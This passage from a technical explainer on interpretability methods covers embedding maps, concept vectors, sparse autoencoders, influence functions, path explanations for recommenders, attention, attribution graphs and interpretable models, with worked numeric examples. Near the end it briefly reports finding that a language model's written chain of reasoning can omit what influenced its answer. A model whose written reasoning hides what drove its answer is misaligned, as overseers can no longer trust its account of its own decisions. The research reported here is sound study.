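This loss penalises placing similar points far apart much more than placing dissimilar points close together. A pair with p = 0.1 that sits so far apart on the map that q = 0.01 adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 contributes −0.02 and does harm only indirectly, by leaving less similarity for other pairs. Minimising the loss therefore keeps neighbours together but does little to preserve large distances.

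The map's similarity curve also falls off more slowly than the bell curve, because a plane has less room to keep points apart. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. The slower curve lets moderately different points spread out. A pair with one hundredth of the maximum similarity sits about 10 units apart, compared with about 2 under the bell curve that t-SNE's predecessor used. This creates some of the white space between clusters.

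UMAP, from 2018, links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1, which depends on how far away the neighbour is by local standards. It then looks for a layout whose similarities v match the weights, by minimising

−Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

Readers can usually trust these maps to show which points are near each other. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) used artificial data to test what else the maps preserve. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map. They also mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 gave a good sense of the distances, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant.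 With 200 points per cluster, no perplexity they tried gave a good result. When they drew 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced dramatic clusters that were not in the data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that many later papers confirmed that distances between clusters can mislead, in UMAP as well, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) adds theorems about t-SNE.

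The warnings have had little effect. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who often make such maps. They found that practitioners still use the maps to compare clusters, and several interviewees thought t-SNE and UMAP were "immune to criticism". Jeon and colleagues somewhat reluctantly propose letting software choose the method and settings for each task.

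Healthy and diseased X-rays can form two distant clusters on a map even if the classifier doesn't separate them by a wide margin. A developer can check the gap by redrawing the map with other settings and random starts, then measuring the separation in the original 2,048 dimensions. *DRtool* (2025) offers a statistical test for this separation, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the points. But even a real gap shows only that the embedding contains the distinction. The clusters might correspond to two hospitals, and the last layer might give that difference no weight. To find out whether the classifier uses the distinction, a developer has to change the embedding along the line between the clusters and observe the class score.

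A t-SNE map of a recommender can also place a user next to a film that the system ranks below more distant ones, because t-SNE normally works with distances while many recommenders use dot products. For example, a user at (2, 1) is 1 unit from a film at (1, 1) and 3.6 units from a film at (4, 4), but the nearer film scores only 3 and the farther one 12.

### Images that excite one unit

A unit is a single number that a layer computes, such as one entry of an embedding. Feature visualisation searches for an image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. It starts from random noise, uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the unit, changes all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats this hundreds of times:

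x ← x + η × ∂/∂x [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activity, η is the step size, and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Ordinary training uses the same kind of procedure but changes the weights instead of the images.

A unit that takes only two pixels as input and computes left minus right has derivatives of 1 and −1. Starting from brightness values of 0.5 and 0.4, a step of 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.3. The search ends at 1 and 0, which is a bright pixel next to a dark one. The picture correctly suggests that the unit detects an edge.

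In a deep network, the penalty strongly influences the picture. As with visual counterfactuals, an unrestricted search tends to produce meaningless noise, while restricting it makes the picture partly reflect the designers' idea of a natural image.

Units often respond to several unrelated things, so an optimised picture full of muzzles and floppy ears does not establish that a unit detects only dogs. Suppose a unit's activity is the larger of a dog score and a car score. The search starts from noise and will raise whichever score is easier to increase, so a picture of dogs will give no hint of the cars. The picture also shows an extreme that no photograph may ever approach, and researchers have even built networks in which the optimised picture is unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. A better-supported claim about dogs would need real photographs from the whole range of the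 unit's activity, and an experiment that switches the unit off and measures whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs.

### Directions that stand for a concept

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 with a method called TCAV. The user starts with a concept, rather than starting with a unit and guessing its concept as in feature visualisation. To study stripes, a user collects photographs of striped things and an assortment of other photographs. The network processes both sets, and the software records the activity in one layer. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

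The next step measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the layer's activity a moves slightly in that direction. If h(a) is the class score as a function of this activity, the directional derivative is

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

For example, a layer might have only two activations, a₁ and a₂, with a zebra score of h = 3a₁ − a₂² and a concept vector for "stripes" of (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the score is (3, −2a₂). For a zebra photograph with a₂ = 0.5, the dot product of the gradient and the concept vector is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so a little more "stripes" would raise the zebra score. For photographs with a₂ = 1 and a₂ = 2, the dot products are 0.2 and −1.4.

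TCAV reports the share of a class's photographs for which S is positive, here two out of three. This share depends on the sign of each value but not its size. The average of the three values is slightly negative, because stripes have their largest effect on the one photograph where they lower the class's score.

A high share may suggest that the network recognises zebras by their stripes, but v may partly point towards grass if most of the striped examples were animals on grass. The user can first compare the share with those for vectors built from random sets of photographs, since a real concept should give a clearly different result. The user can also rebuild v from striped shirts and curtains. A stronger test is to edit the stripes out of zebra photographs and check whether the label changes, because saturation affects this derivative too.

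### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can find only concepts that someone thought of testing. A sparse autoencoder looks for them without a list. It is a second, smaller network that receives the activity a of a layer and rewrites it as a combination of features from a dictionary, using as few of them as possible. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a standard version with two steps:

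h = max(0, W(a − b) + c)

â = Dh + b

The first step computes an activity for every feature and sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the original activity by adding up the features' directions, the columns of D, in proportion to h. The weights W and D and the offsets b and c come from training, which minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. The dictionary is often larger than the layer, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have units. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026), for example, allows at most K active features per input.

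The penalty on feature activations affects which concepts appear. Suppose an item's embedding is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains "clothing" in the direction (1, 0), "for women" in the direction (0, 1), and "women's dress" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the embedding exactly by activating the first two features at 3 and 4, or the third alone at 5. The total activation is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using "women's dress" alone. The "clothing" feature then stays inactive for a dress, and anyone who interprets it as "clothing" will be wrong about dresses. Researchers call this feature absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce it by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the activity on their own, which encourages those features to represent general concepts.

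The features come without names. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, generate a short description of each feature from ten images that strongly activated it and ten that did not, five of which were chosen because they resembled the first ten. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead works with CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, and picks the word whose embedding best matches the feature. For recommenders, *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds a confidence score to each description.

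GPT-4.1 gave names about skin tone to some features that supported the label "mole" in a classifier of skin lesions. De Santis and colleagues think the highlighting in the images they showed GPT-4.1 misled the model. They call a concept name "only a hypothesis", so they don't use the autoencoder's features directly as explanations.

### From features to a classifier that uses them

De Santis and colleagues use the features to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and a new layer learns to predict these marks from the original network's embedding. A final linear layer combines the concept scores. In the version for everyday images, "modem" and "radio" share concepts for antennas and ports, but indicator lights count towards "modem"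 and control knobs towards "radio".

In March 2026, MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* described the work as restricting each prediction to five concepts. In the paper, however, five is the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score, so a single prediction may use more.

| Images | Original black box | Concept model, average of five concepts | Best earlier concept model at the same setting |
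|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 everyday classes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The concept model beats earlier ones but is 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the black box. Its advantage is that people can test its explanations directly. In one case it mistook a lesion for a basal cell carcinoma, largely because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the label.

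This describes a model with new final layers, not the original network, which may combine the same embedding in other ways. The concept scores also come from a layer that people can't read, and they may carry information unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage. De Santis and colleagues measured leakage on the bird images by replacing the concepts with random words. The real concepts gave higher accuracy with three to five concepts per prediction, but the random words did about as well with ten or more, so accuracy at that setting is no evidence that the names mean anything.

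Other groups are working on the same trade-off. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts one at a time, choosing each to fix the current model's failures, and uses fewer concepts on easy images. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of California, San Diego, have combined discovered features with concepts that people define in advance.

### Features inside recommenders

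A recommender's embeddings need a different measure of reconstruction, because what matters is the score they produce together. Take the user at (2, 1) and the film at (1, 1), with a score of 3. Rebuilding the film as (1.2, 1.1) or as (1.1, 0.8) gives the same squared error of 0.05, but the first changes the score to 3.5 and the second leaves it at 3. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore add a second error term:

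α‖e − ẽ‖² + β(y − ỹ)²

where e is the original embedding, ẽ its reconstruction, and y and ỹ the recommender's scores with each. A larger β made the recommendation lists more like the originals, but beyond a certain point the features became harder to interpret.

The autoencoder used only 22 features for MovieLens. GPT-4.5 could label some of them as comedy, horror or 1990s action, although the recommender had never been given genres. In one recommender, the 50 films that most activated the "horror" feature were all horror films. Other labels fit less well. For music from Last.FM, the top ten artists for a "country" feature were all country artists, but only 56% of the top 50 were. These figures cover only the items that most activated each feature, which are the ones GPT-4.5 was given when it chose the label.

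Changing a feature gives stronger evidence of what it does than reading its label. When Arviv and colleagues increased one feature in Bob Dylan's representation, he rose into the top 30 for listeners of metal, contemporary pop and electronic music, so the feature affects the ranking. A company could use the same method to promote an artist to people with no previous interest in him, without retraining the model.

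Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, did something similar with fashion products on Amazon. They found a group of features associated with women's products, and changing them shifted the balance between men's and women's items while leaving the lists largely the same. Their measure of a feature's coherence should be interpreted more cautiously, because it is based on whether the items that activate the feature have similar embeddings in the recommender. A feature can therefore score well even if people see nothing in common among the items.

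A plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that the model represents the concept and uses it, since autoencoders have produced such labels even for networks with random weights. To support that claim, the label should also predict the feature's activity on new items, including those that activate it weakly, and removing the feature from the original model should change the outputs that the label implies.

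### Tracing a decision to training examples

All of these features come from training data, and sometimes the most useful picture is a training example. The simplest method computes the embedding of a new image and displays the training images with the closest embeddings. For example, a doctor might see a suspicious mole next to five similar moles, each labelled with its diagnosis.

Closeness doesn't establish that the five examples affected the diagnosis, though it is natural to read them as the reasons for it. If the training set contains twenty near-copies of one mole, removing any single copy will hardly change the model. Measuring an example's effect requires comparing the trained model with one trained without it. Retraining a large network once per example is rarely feasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so researchers estimate the result.

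Training finds parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Influence functions give one example z a slightly different weight and calculate how the minimum would move. Removing the example means lowering its weight by 1/n, which gives

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here f is the output to explain and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on the example z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. The main approximation treats removing a whole example as an infinitesimal change in that example's weight.

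The size of the error can be seen in a model with one parameter, θ, which predicts a film's rating as the average of three ratings, 5, 5 and 2, so θ = 4. With a loss of ½(θ − r)² for a rating r, H is 1 and the derivative for the rating of 2 is 4 − 2 = 2. The formula gives an increase of 2/3 in the average when this rating is removed, but the true increase is 1. With 300 ratings in the same proportions, the estimate is 2/300 and the true increase is 2/299, so the error is close to zero.

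Influence functions are harder to apply to deep networks. For the 25 million weights of ResNet-50, H would have more than 600 trillion entries, so programs approximate it. The formula also relies on training having reached a minimum, which often doesn't happen with large networks. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) cites work that found serious difficulties with influence functions in deep learning.

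TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. As *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) sets out, it adds up a term for each training step j that used the example:

Σⱼ ηⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇ℓ(θⱼ, z)

where ηⱼ is the size of the step. If f is the loss on the case under examination, a positive sum means that the example helped the model with that case. This is an approximation too, because it treats f as a straight line within each step and ignores how one step alters the later ones.

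In recommenders, influence estimates can help correct the training data. IF4URec estimates each training sample's effect and reweights the samples to reduce bias in the recommendations. ACCENT, the explainer that accounts for a film's absence from the training records, also uses influence estimates.

A list of influential examples can help a developer find mislabelled or duplicate training examples. It can also give the impression that a single training example determined the model's output for a new case. To check this, the developer can delete the example, or the whole group of near-copies, and retrain the model. The developer should repeat the test with different random starts, because outputs can vary between training runs even when the data is identical.

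## Diagrams of the path from input to decision

Unlike a heatmap or a map of embeddings, a diagram of boxes and arrows suggests that each step led to the next. Some arrows represent facts in a database, and others represent activity inside the network. In a few models, the diagram shows the actual steps of the calculation.

### Facts as a route to a film

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. "*Alien*, directed by, Ridley Scott" is one link, and software can follow it in either direction. A path explanation is a chain of such links from the user to the recommended item:

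user → watched → *Alien* → directed by → Ridley Scott → directed → *The Martian*

Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality*, give a template that turns the chain into a sentence, with blanks for the two films and their shared director. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) says that a service can also draw the chain as a small network with a tool such as Neo4j, but that knowledge graphs are costly to build.

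Many valid paths usually connect a user to a recommended film. In one graph built for MovieLens, each film has about 65 links to facts such as its actors and director. A user with 100 films can therefore reach about 6,500 facts in two steps, counting repeats, and each fact may lead to more films. Researchers often limit paths to three links because longer ones are harder to follow, but the system still has to choose among the remaining paths.

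### Choosing a path after the recommendation

The simplest design recommends an item first and looks for a path afterwards. Ai, Azizi and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Heterogeneous Knowledge Base Embeddings for Explainable Recommendation*, built such a system for Amazon products. It gives every entity and every type of link an embedding, and training adjusts these so that

embedding of *Alien* + embedding of "directed by" ≈ embedding of Ridley Scott

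To recommend products, the system adds the embedding of "purchase" to the user's embedding and ranks the products by their dot product with the sum. A separate search then starts from both the user and the recommended product and looks for entities that both can reach. For each shared entity, it multiplies two probabilities computed from the embeddings, one for the user's side and one for the product's, to score the path. It shows the path with the highest score.

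For example, the system recommended a wall charger to one customer. The search found a path through an iPad keyboard case, with probabilities of 27.80% from the customer's side and 26.57% from the charger's, for a product of 7.39%. A path through the category "chargers" reached only 0.78%. The explanation would be that the customer often buys products that sell together with the keyboard case, and the charger also sells together with it.

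Such a path may include unrecorded links, because the probabilities come from the embeddings. Ai and colleagues allowed this because their data is so sparse that a chain of recorded links often doesn't exist.

A small example shows how separate the path is from the recommendation. Let the user's embedding be (1, 0), "watched" (1, 1) and *The Martian* (2, 1). Adding the first two gives (2, 1), and the dot product of that sum with the film's embedding gives a recommendation score of 5. Now let "directed by" be (0, 2) and Ridley Scott (2, 3). Adding "directed by" to either the user's sum or the film's embedding gives exactly Scott's embedding, so the director path looks convincing. But the system computed the score without using the embeddings for "directed by" or Scott. Changing Scott's embedding to (−5, 7) would change the explanation but not the recommendation.

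Facts about directors may still have pulled the embeddings of Scott's films together during training. Ai and colleagues measured the value of such facts with NDCG, a score that rises when the items people later choose appear nearer the top of the list. For beauty products, adding the other types of link to the purchase records raised NDCG from 2.5% to 6.4%. But that gain came from the whole graph's effect on all the embeddings, and the displayed path doesn't show which facts were responsible.

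The earlier toy recommender, f = 2a + b + 3ab − c, doesn't use facts about directors even in this indirect way. If an editor deleted Scott's name from the database, the path from *Alien* to *The Martian* would disappear, but the score would stay at 5. The path also leaves out the 3 points from the interaction with *Blade Runner*.

Paths don't show when an input lowers a score either. If the graph records languages, a valid path runs from *Notting Hill* through "English" to *The Martian*. This path makes *Notting Hill* look like a reason for recommending *The Martian*, although *Notting Hill* lowers the score by 1.

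### An agent that walks to the item

Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, object that paths found after a decision is made are detached from that decision. Their system, PGPR, finds items by walking through the graph. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding good outcomes.

The agent starts at the user and takes three steps. At each step, a small network receives the embeddings of the user, the current entity, the previous entity and the link between those two. It outputs a probability for each link that leads onwards. Some entities have thousands of links, so the system first discards all but the 250 that score highest for this user. A walk that ends at an item earns

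reward = max(0, the item's score for this user / the highest score of any item for this user)

and any other walk earns 0. The score is again a dot product of embeddings, much like the one in Ai and colleagues' system. Training makes walks that earn more than expected more probable.

To make recommendations, PGPR typically follows the 25 most probable first steps, then the 5 most probable continuations of each, then the most probable last step from each of those, for a total of 125 walks. If several walks reach the same item, the most probable one becomes its explanation. PGPR then ranks the items by their rewards.

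Suppose the agent reaches *The Martian* through *Alien* and Scott with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for a path probability of 0.12. Another path, through *Blade Runner* and Scott, has a probability of 0.06, so the user sees the *Alien* path. The path to *Gravity* through "science fiction" is more probable than either, at 0.20. But if the rewards are 0.9 for *The Martian* and 0.7 for *Gravity*, *The Martian* ranks first, because the reward depends only on the user and the final item, not on the path.

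The path therefore accurately records how the system found *The Martian*, but it doesn't explain why the film ranks above *Gravity*. Xian and colleagues claim that their explanations "directly reflect how the decisions are generated", but this is true only of how the system selects candidates. Even there, the path shows which steps the network chose but not why it chose them, which depends on the network's weights.

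*Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning* (Zhu, Xian and colleagues, 2021) tries to tie the displayed reasons more closely to the ranking by giving weights to rules such as "people who buy from a brand will buy its other products". An item's ranking score combines an embedding score with the weights of the rules that connect the user to the item, and the displayed paths have to follow the rules that matter most for that user. However, the paper measures faithfulness by checking whether the displayed paths use a similar mix of rules to the user's past purchases. By that measure, paths through the director could look faithful for a user who has watched many of Scott's films, even if the toy formula had made the recommendation.

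### Writing the path like a sentence

Following existing links limits what a system can recommend. Geng, Fu and colleagues, in *Path Language Modeling over Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Recommendation*, found that in three collections of Amazon purchases, between 36% and 41% of the items in the test data couldn't be reached within three links. Even with five links, 12% to 19% couldn't be reached. A system like PGPR can't recommend such an item, however well it suits the user, and the paths it displays for other items don't show that anything was left out.

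Their alternative, PLM, treats a path as a sentence in which every entity and every type of link is a word. They generated training sentences by random walks from users to items those users had bought, and trained a transformer to predict each next word. Given a user, the model generates a path word by word until it reaches an item. PLM ranks items by the probability of the whole path, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. So the path affects the ranking, which it doesn't in PGPR.

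PLM may also write links that are not in the graph, which the researchers intended because it lets the model reach more items. In one example, a customer had bought lemonade made with "California-sourced citrus". No three-link path led from there to a brand of walnuts that the customer later bought, but PLM connected the citrus to other Californian products and recommended the walnuts. Because it can write links that are not in the graph, PLM can also credit a film to the wrong director.

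Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, prevent this in their system, PEARLM, with constrained decoding. Before the system chooses each next word, it looks up which words the graph allows at that point and changes the model's scores:

score of word t = the model's score, if the graph allows t next; −∞ otherwise

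Softmax turns a score of −∞ into a probability of 0. Suppose the path so far is "user, watched, *Alien*, directed by", and the model gives James Cameron 50%, Ridley Scott 30% and Sigourney Weaver 20%. Only Scott continues this path in the graph, so his probability rises to 100%. After the next word, "directed", the model might give *Gravity* 55%, *The Martian* 30% and *Gladiator* 15%. Scott didn't direct *Gravity*, so the constraint removes it and leaves *The Martian* with 67% and *Gladiator* with 33%.

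With the constraint, every finished path consists of real links, whereas most of the paths PEARLM and PLM generated without it contained at least one false link. Balloccu and colleagues call the share of paths without false links the "path faithfulness rate", but it measures only whether the links exist in the graph. In the example, the model's first choice was Cameron, but the final path doesn't show this.

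The constraint gives the director a real role in the computation, because only his films can follow his name. But the transformer uses the whole path, including the user, to select among those films. It may have selected *The Martian* for reasons unrelated to Scott, and it might have reached the film through "science fiction" if he had not been in the graph.

| Design | What ranks the items | What the path does | Can it contain a false link? |
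|---|---|---|---|
| Search after the recommendation | Embedding score | Nothing | Yes |
| PGPR | Embedding score | Selects candidates | No |
| PLM | Probability of the whole path | Selects and ranks items | Yes |
| PEARLM | Average probability of the path's words | Selects and ranks items | No |

Newer path generators may be harder to read. In *SPRIG*, Hangöbl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) replace each item's name with three codes derived from its content, so that similar items share their first codes. For a collection of 18,415 music tracks, 768 codes are enough. Software can translate the finished codes back into a title, but the model chooses the item one code at a time, and users can't tell what each code stands for because it has no name. The researchers leave recovering readable justifications to future work.

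### Attention diagrams

Other diagrams draw their arrows from activity inside the network. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions, such as the films in a history. For each position, the model computes a query vector q, and for every position j that it can draw on, a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ:

weightⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ × vⱼ

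where d is the length of the query and key vectors. An attention diagram draws a line for each weight and makes the line thicker when the weight is larger.

A thick line doesn't always mean a large contribution, because the contribution also depends on the value vectors. Suppose the scaled scores for *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Notting Hill* are 2, 1 and 0, so their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If their value vectors would add 0.1, 3 and −1 to the score of *The Martian* before weighting, their contributions are 0.07, 0.73 and −0.09. *Alien* gets the thickest line, but *Blade Runner* contributes about ten times as much.

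The number of diagrams is another difficulty. The transformer in SPRIG has 6 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so every path comes with 72 diagrams, and anyone who shows only one has to justify the choice. After the first layer, each position also holds a mixture of information from different positions, so a line that starts at *Alien* in the fourth layer may carry information from *Notting Hill*. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights count as explanations.

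### Surrogate decision trees

A decision tree looks more like a chain of reasons, since the answer to each question leads to another question or to a decision. To build a tree as a surrogate, a developer runs the black box on many inputs and fits the tree to its outputs instead of the true labels. The fitting procedure tries the available questions, keeps the one that best separates the outputs, and repeats this within each branch. Trepan, an algorithm that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s, also generates artificial inputs for the network to label, so that the lower branches don't run out of data.

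In the toy example, *The Martian* outscores its rival, which has 2 points, only for viewers who have seen both science-fiction films. For someone who has seen only *Alien*, the two films tie, and suppose the service then puts the rival first. A tree with two questions reproduces this:

- Watched *Alien*? If not, the rival comes first.
- If so, watched *Blade Runner*? If so, *The Martian* comes first. If not, the rival does.

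The tree agrees with the formula on all eight histories. It leaves out *Notting Hill*, which changes the score but never the winner.

High agreement can be misleading. A tree that always predicts "the rival" matches the black box on six of the eight histories, and on 95% of real users if 95% of them have not seen both films. Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that the tree uses the same inputs as the black box. Suppose the users in the sample who had seen *Solaris* were exactly those who had seen both films. A tree with the single question "Watched *Solaris*?" would then agree with the black box on every user in the sample, although the formula has no term for *Solaris*. A user who relied on that tree and removed *Solaris* from their history would still get the same recommendation.

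Complex models need larger trees. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, and it is then no easier to read than the black box. For photographs, questions about single pixels would mean nothing to a person, so the developer first needs named features.

### Attribution graphs

A language model is a kind of classifier, since it scores every possible next word. In 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing paths between a language model's internal features. The resulting attribution graph has the input words at one end and a predicted word at the other, with the features that influenced the prediction in between.

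The network's own units are too ambiguous for such a graph, so the researchers built a replacement model. It keeps the attention layers but replaces the blocks between them, which process each position separately, with a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time, as in a sparse autoencoder, but they are trained to reproduce a block's output from its input rather than to reconstruct the input itself.

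In Anthropic's tests, the largest replacement model predicted the same next word as the original model only about half the time. To explain the original model's output for a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms, which are the differences between the original activity and the replacement's version of it. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed for that prompt. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original output, and the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight.

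For example, suppose a "space" feature has an activity of 5, a "survival" feature 3, and an error term 2. If their weights towards a later feature are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, they contribute 4, 0.6 and 1, for a total of 5.6. A full graph has too many arrows to read, so the software prunes it. If it keeps the largest contributions until they cover 80% of the total, it keeps "space" and the error term and drops "survival". The error term has no arrows leading into it, so the graph can't show where it comes from, even though it supplies 18% of the later feature's activity.

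Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Researchers can test an attribution graph against the original model. One graph suggested that a model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first activating features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". A path through a film database can be tested this way inside the recommender only if the recommender uses the database.

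The newest kind of displayed path is a chain of reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The model generates each word based on the words before it, so the text can affect the answer, as the path can in PLM. But experiments have found that the text can omit things that influenced the answer.

### Models built around a readable step

Some researchers avoid the problem of matching a diagram to a computation by designing a model that has to pass through readable steps. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and others introduced in 2019, classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of embeddings. The model also stores a set of prototypes for each species, and each prototype is the embedding of a patch from a training image. For each prototype, the model finds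 the closest patch in the new photograph and computes

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

If the squared distances to a species' two prototypes are 0.5 and 3, the similarities are about 1.10 and 0.29. With weights of 1, the score is 1.39. The diagram can show each pair of patches next to its similarity, and the similarities add up to the score the model uses. The diagram can't show in what respect the patches are alike. Two wings may have similar embeddings because of their markings, their colour or the lighting, and the network that computes the embeddings is still a black box.

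Concept bottleneck models, described earlier, use names instead of examples. In the form that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, the concepts come from people, who mark them in the training images. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label might be the severity of arthritis. Developers can train the concept predictor and the final classifier separately, or together with a loss that combines errors in the label and errors in the concepts:

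loss = label error + λ × concept error

A small λ tends to favour accurate labels at the expense of accurate concepts.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a widely cited 2019 article that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasons that a separate explanation can't agree completely with the original model, because it would then be equivalent to that model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person relying on it usually can't tell which one.

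She adds that even a correct explanation may give too little detail to act on. A heatmap shows which parts of the input a classifier used but not how it used them, and the heatmaps for two different labels can be nearly the same. Black boxes also make data errors harder to spot. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, can use more than a hundred inputs, and a typing mistake in one of them may go unnoticed.

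Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, interpretable models are often no less accurate than black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Many models can fit such data about equally well, so a simple one is likely to be among them. In data from Florida, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model with the same performance exists.

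The proposal therefore depends on whether such a model exists for the task, which is harder to establish for photographs. A pixel means nothing on its own, so a model has to learn features before it can apply rules. ProtoPNet came within about 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of the ordinary networks it was based on, and the concept models of De Santis and colleagues lost between 3 and 7 points. Losses of that size might be acceptable for identifying birds but not for detecting cancer. A hospital would also have to count the errors that doctors can catch because they can read the model, and the model's accuracy figures don't include these.

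The evidence on the accuracy of path-based recommenders is mixed. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that ranking items directly by embeddings slightly outperformed PGPR. Hangöbl and colleagues compared their path generator with SASRec, which ranks the whole catalogue without using paths. On films, the two were almost level, with NDCG scores of 0.124 and 0.126. On music, SASRec scored 0.189 and the path generator only 0.067. Hangöbl and colleagues call the comparison indicative because the two systems search the catalogue differently, and they think SASRec also benefited from the order in which people listen to tracks. But Balloccu and colleagues report that PEARLM beat three graph-based recommenders that don't produce paths. On films, it scored 0.44, against 0.31 for the best of the three.

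None of these catalogues had more than about 65,000 items, so the results are weak evidence about a service with billions of videos. They also don't show whether an interpretable recommender can be accurate, because a path generator still uses a transformer with tens of millions of parameters to choose every link, which doesn't meet Rudin's standard.

Another objection to concept bottlenecks is the leakage mentioned earlier. Suppose a model outputs 0.91 for "striped" for an image of a zebra and 0.97 for an image of a tiger. A person would read both numbers as "striped", but the final layer can use the difference to tell the animals apart. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their concepts recorded only whether an image showed a 4 or a 5, yet a second model could use the fractional values to distinguish odd from even among the other digits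 better than chance.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the information in the decimals and usually reduces accuracy. Leakage is still possible, because a large set of yes-or-no concepts can encode extra information in its combinations. Twenty such concepts have more than a million possible combinations.

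## What mathematical results say these methods can and cannot show

Rudin's argument covers every separate explanation of a black box. Mathematicians have proved narrower results about particular methods, including a guarantee that people often cite in favour of SHAP.

### The conditions that single out Shapley values

Shapley values are the only attributions that meet four conditions, which *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists with their formulas:

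- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the score with all the inputs and the score with none.
- Missingness: an input that never changes the score, whichever other inputs are present, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always change the score by the same amount get the same attribution.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two simpler scores, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two.

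The toy recommender, f = 2a + b + 3ab − c, illustrates why only one answer is possible. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by splitting a score into parts, each of which contributes only when every member of some group is present. The toy formula already has this form. In the part 2a, missingness gives *Blade Runner* and *Notting Hill* 0, so efficiency leaves 2 points for *Alien*. In the part 3ab, *Notting Hill* gets 0 and symmetry splits the 3 points equally between the other two films. The parts b and −c are handled like 2a. Linearity then requires adding the results, which gives *Alien* 3.5, *Blade Runner* 2.5 and *Notting Hill* −1, the same values as averaging over all orders.

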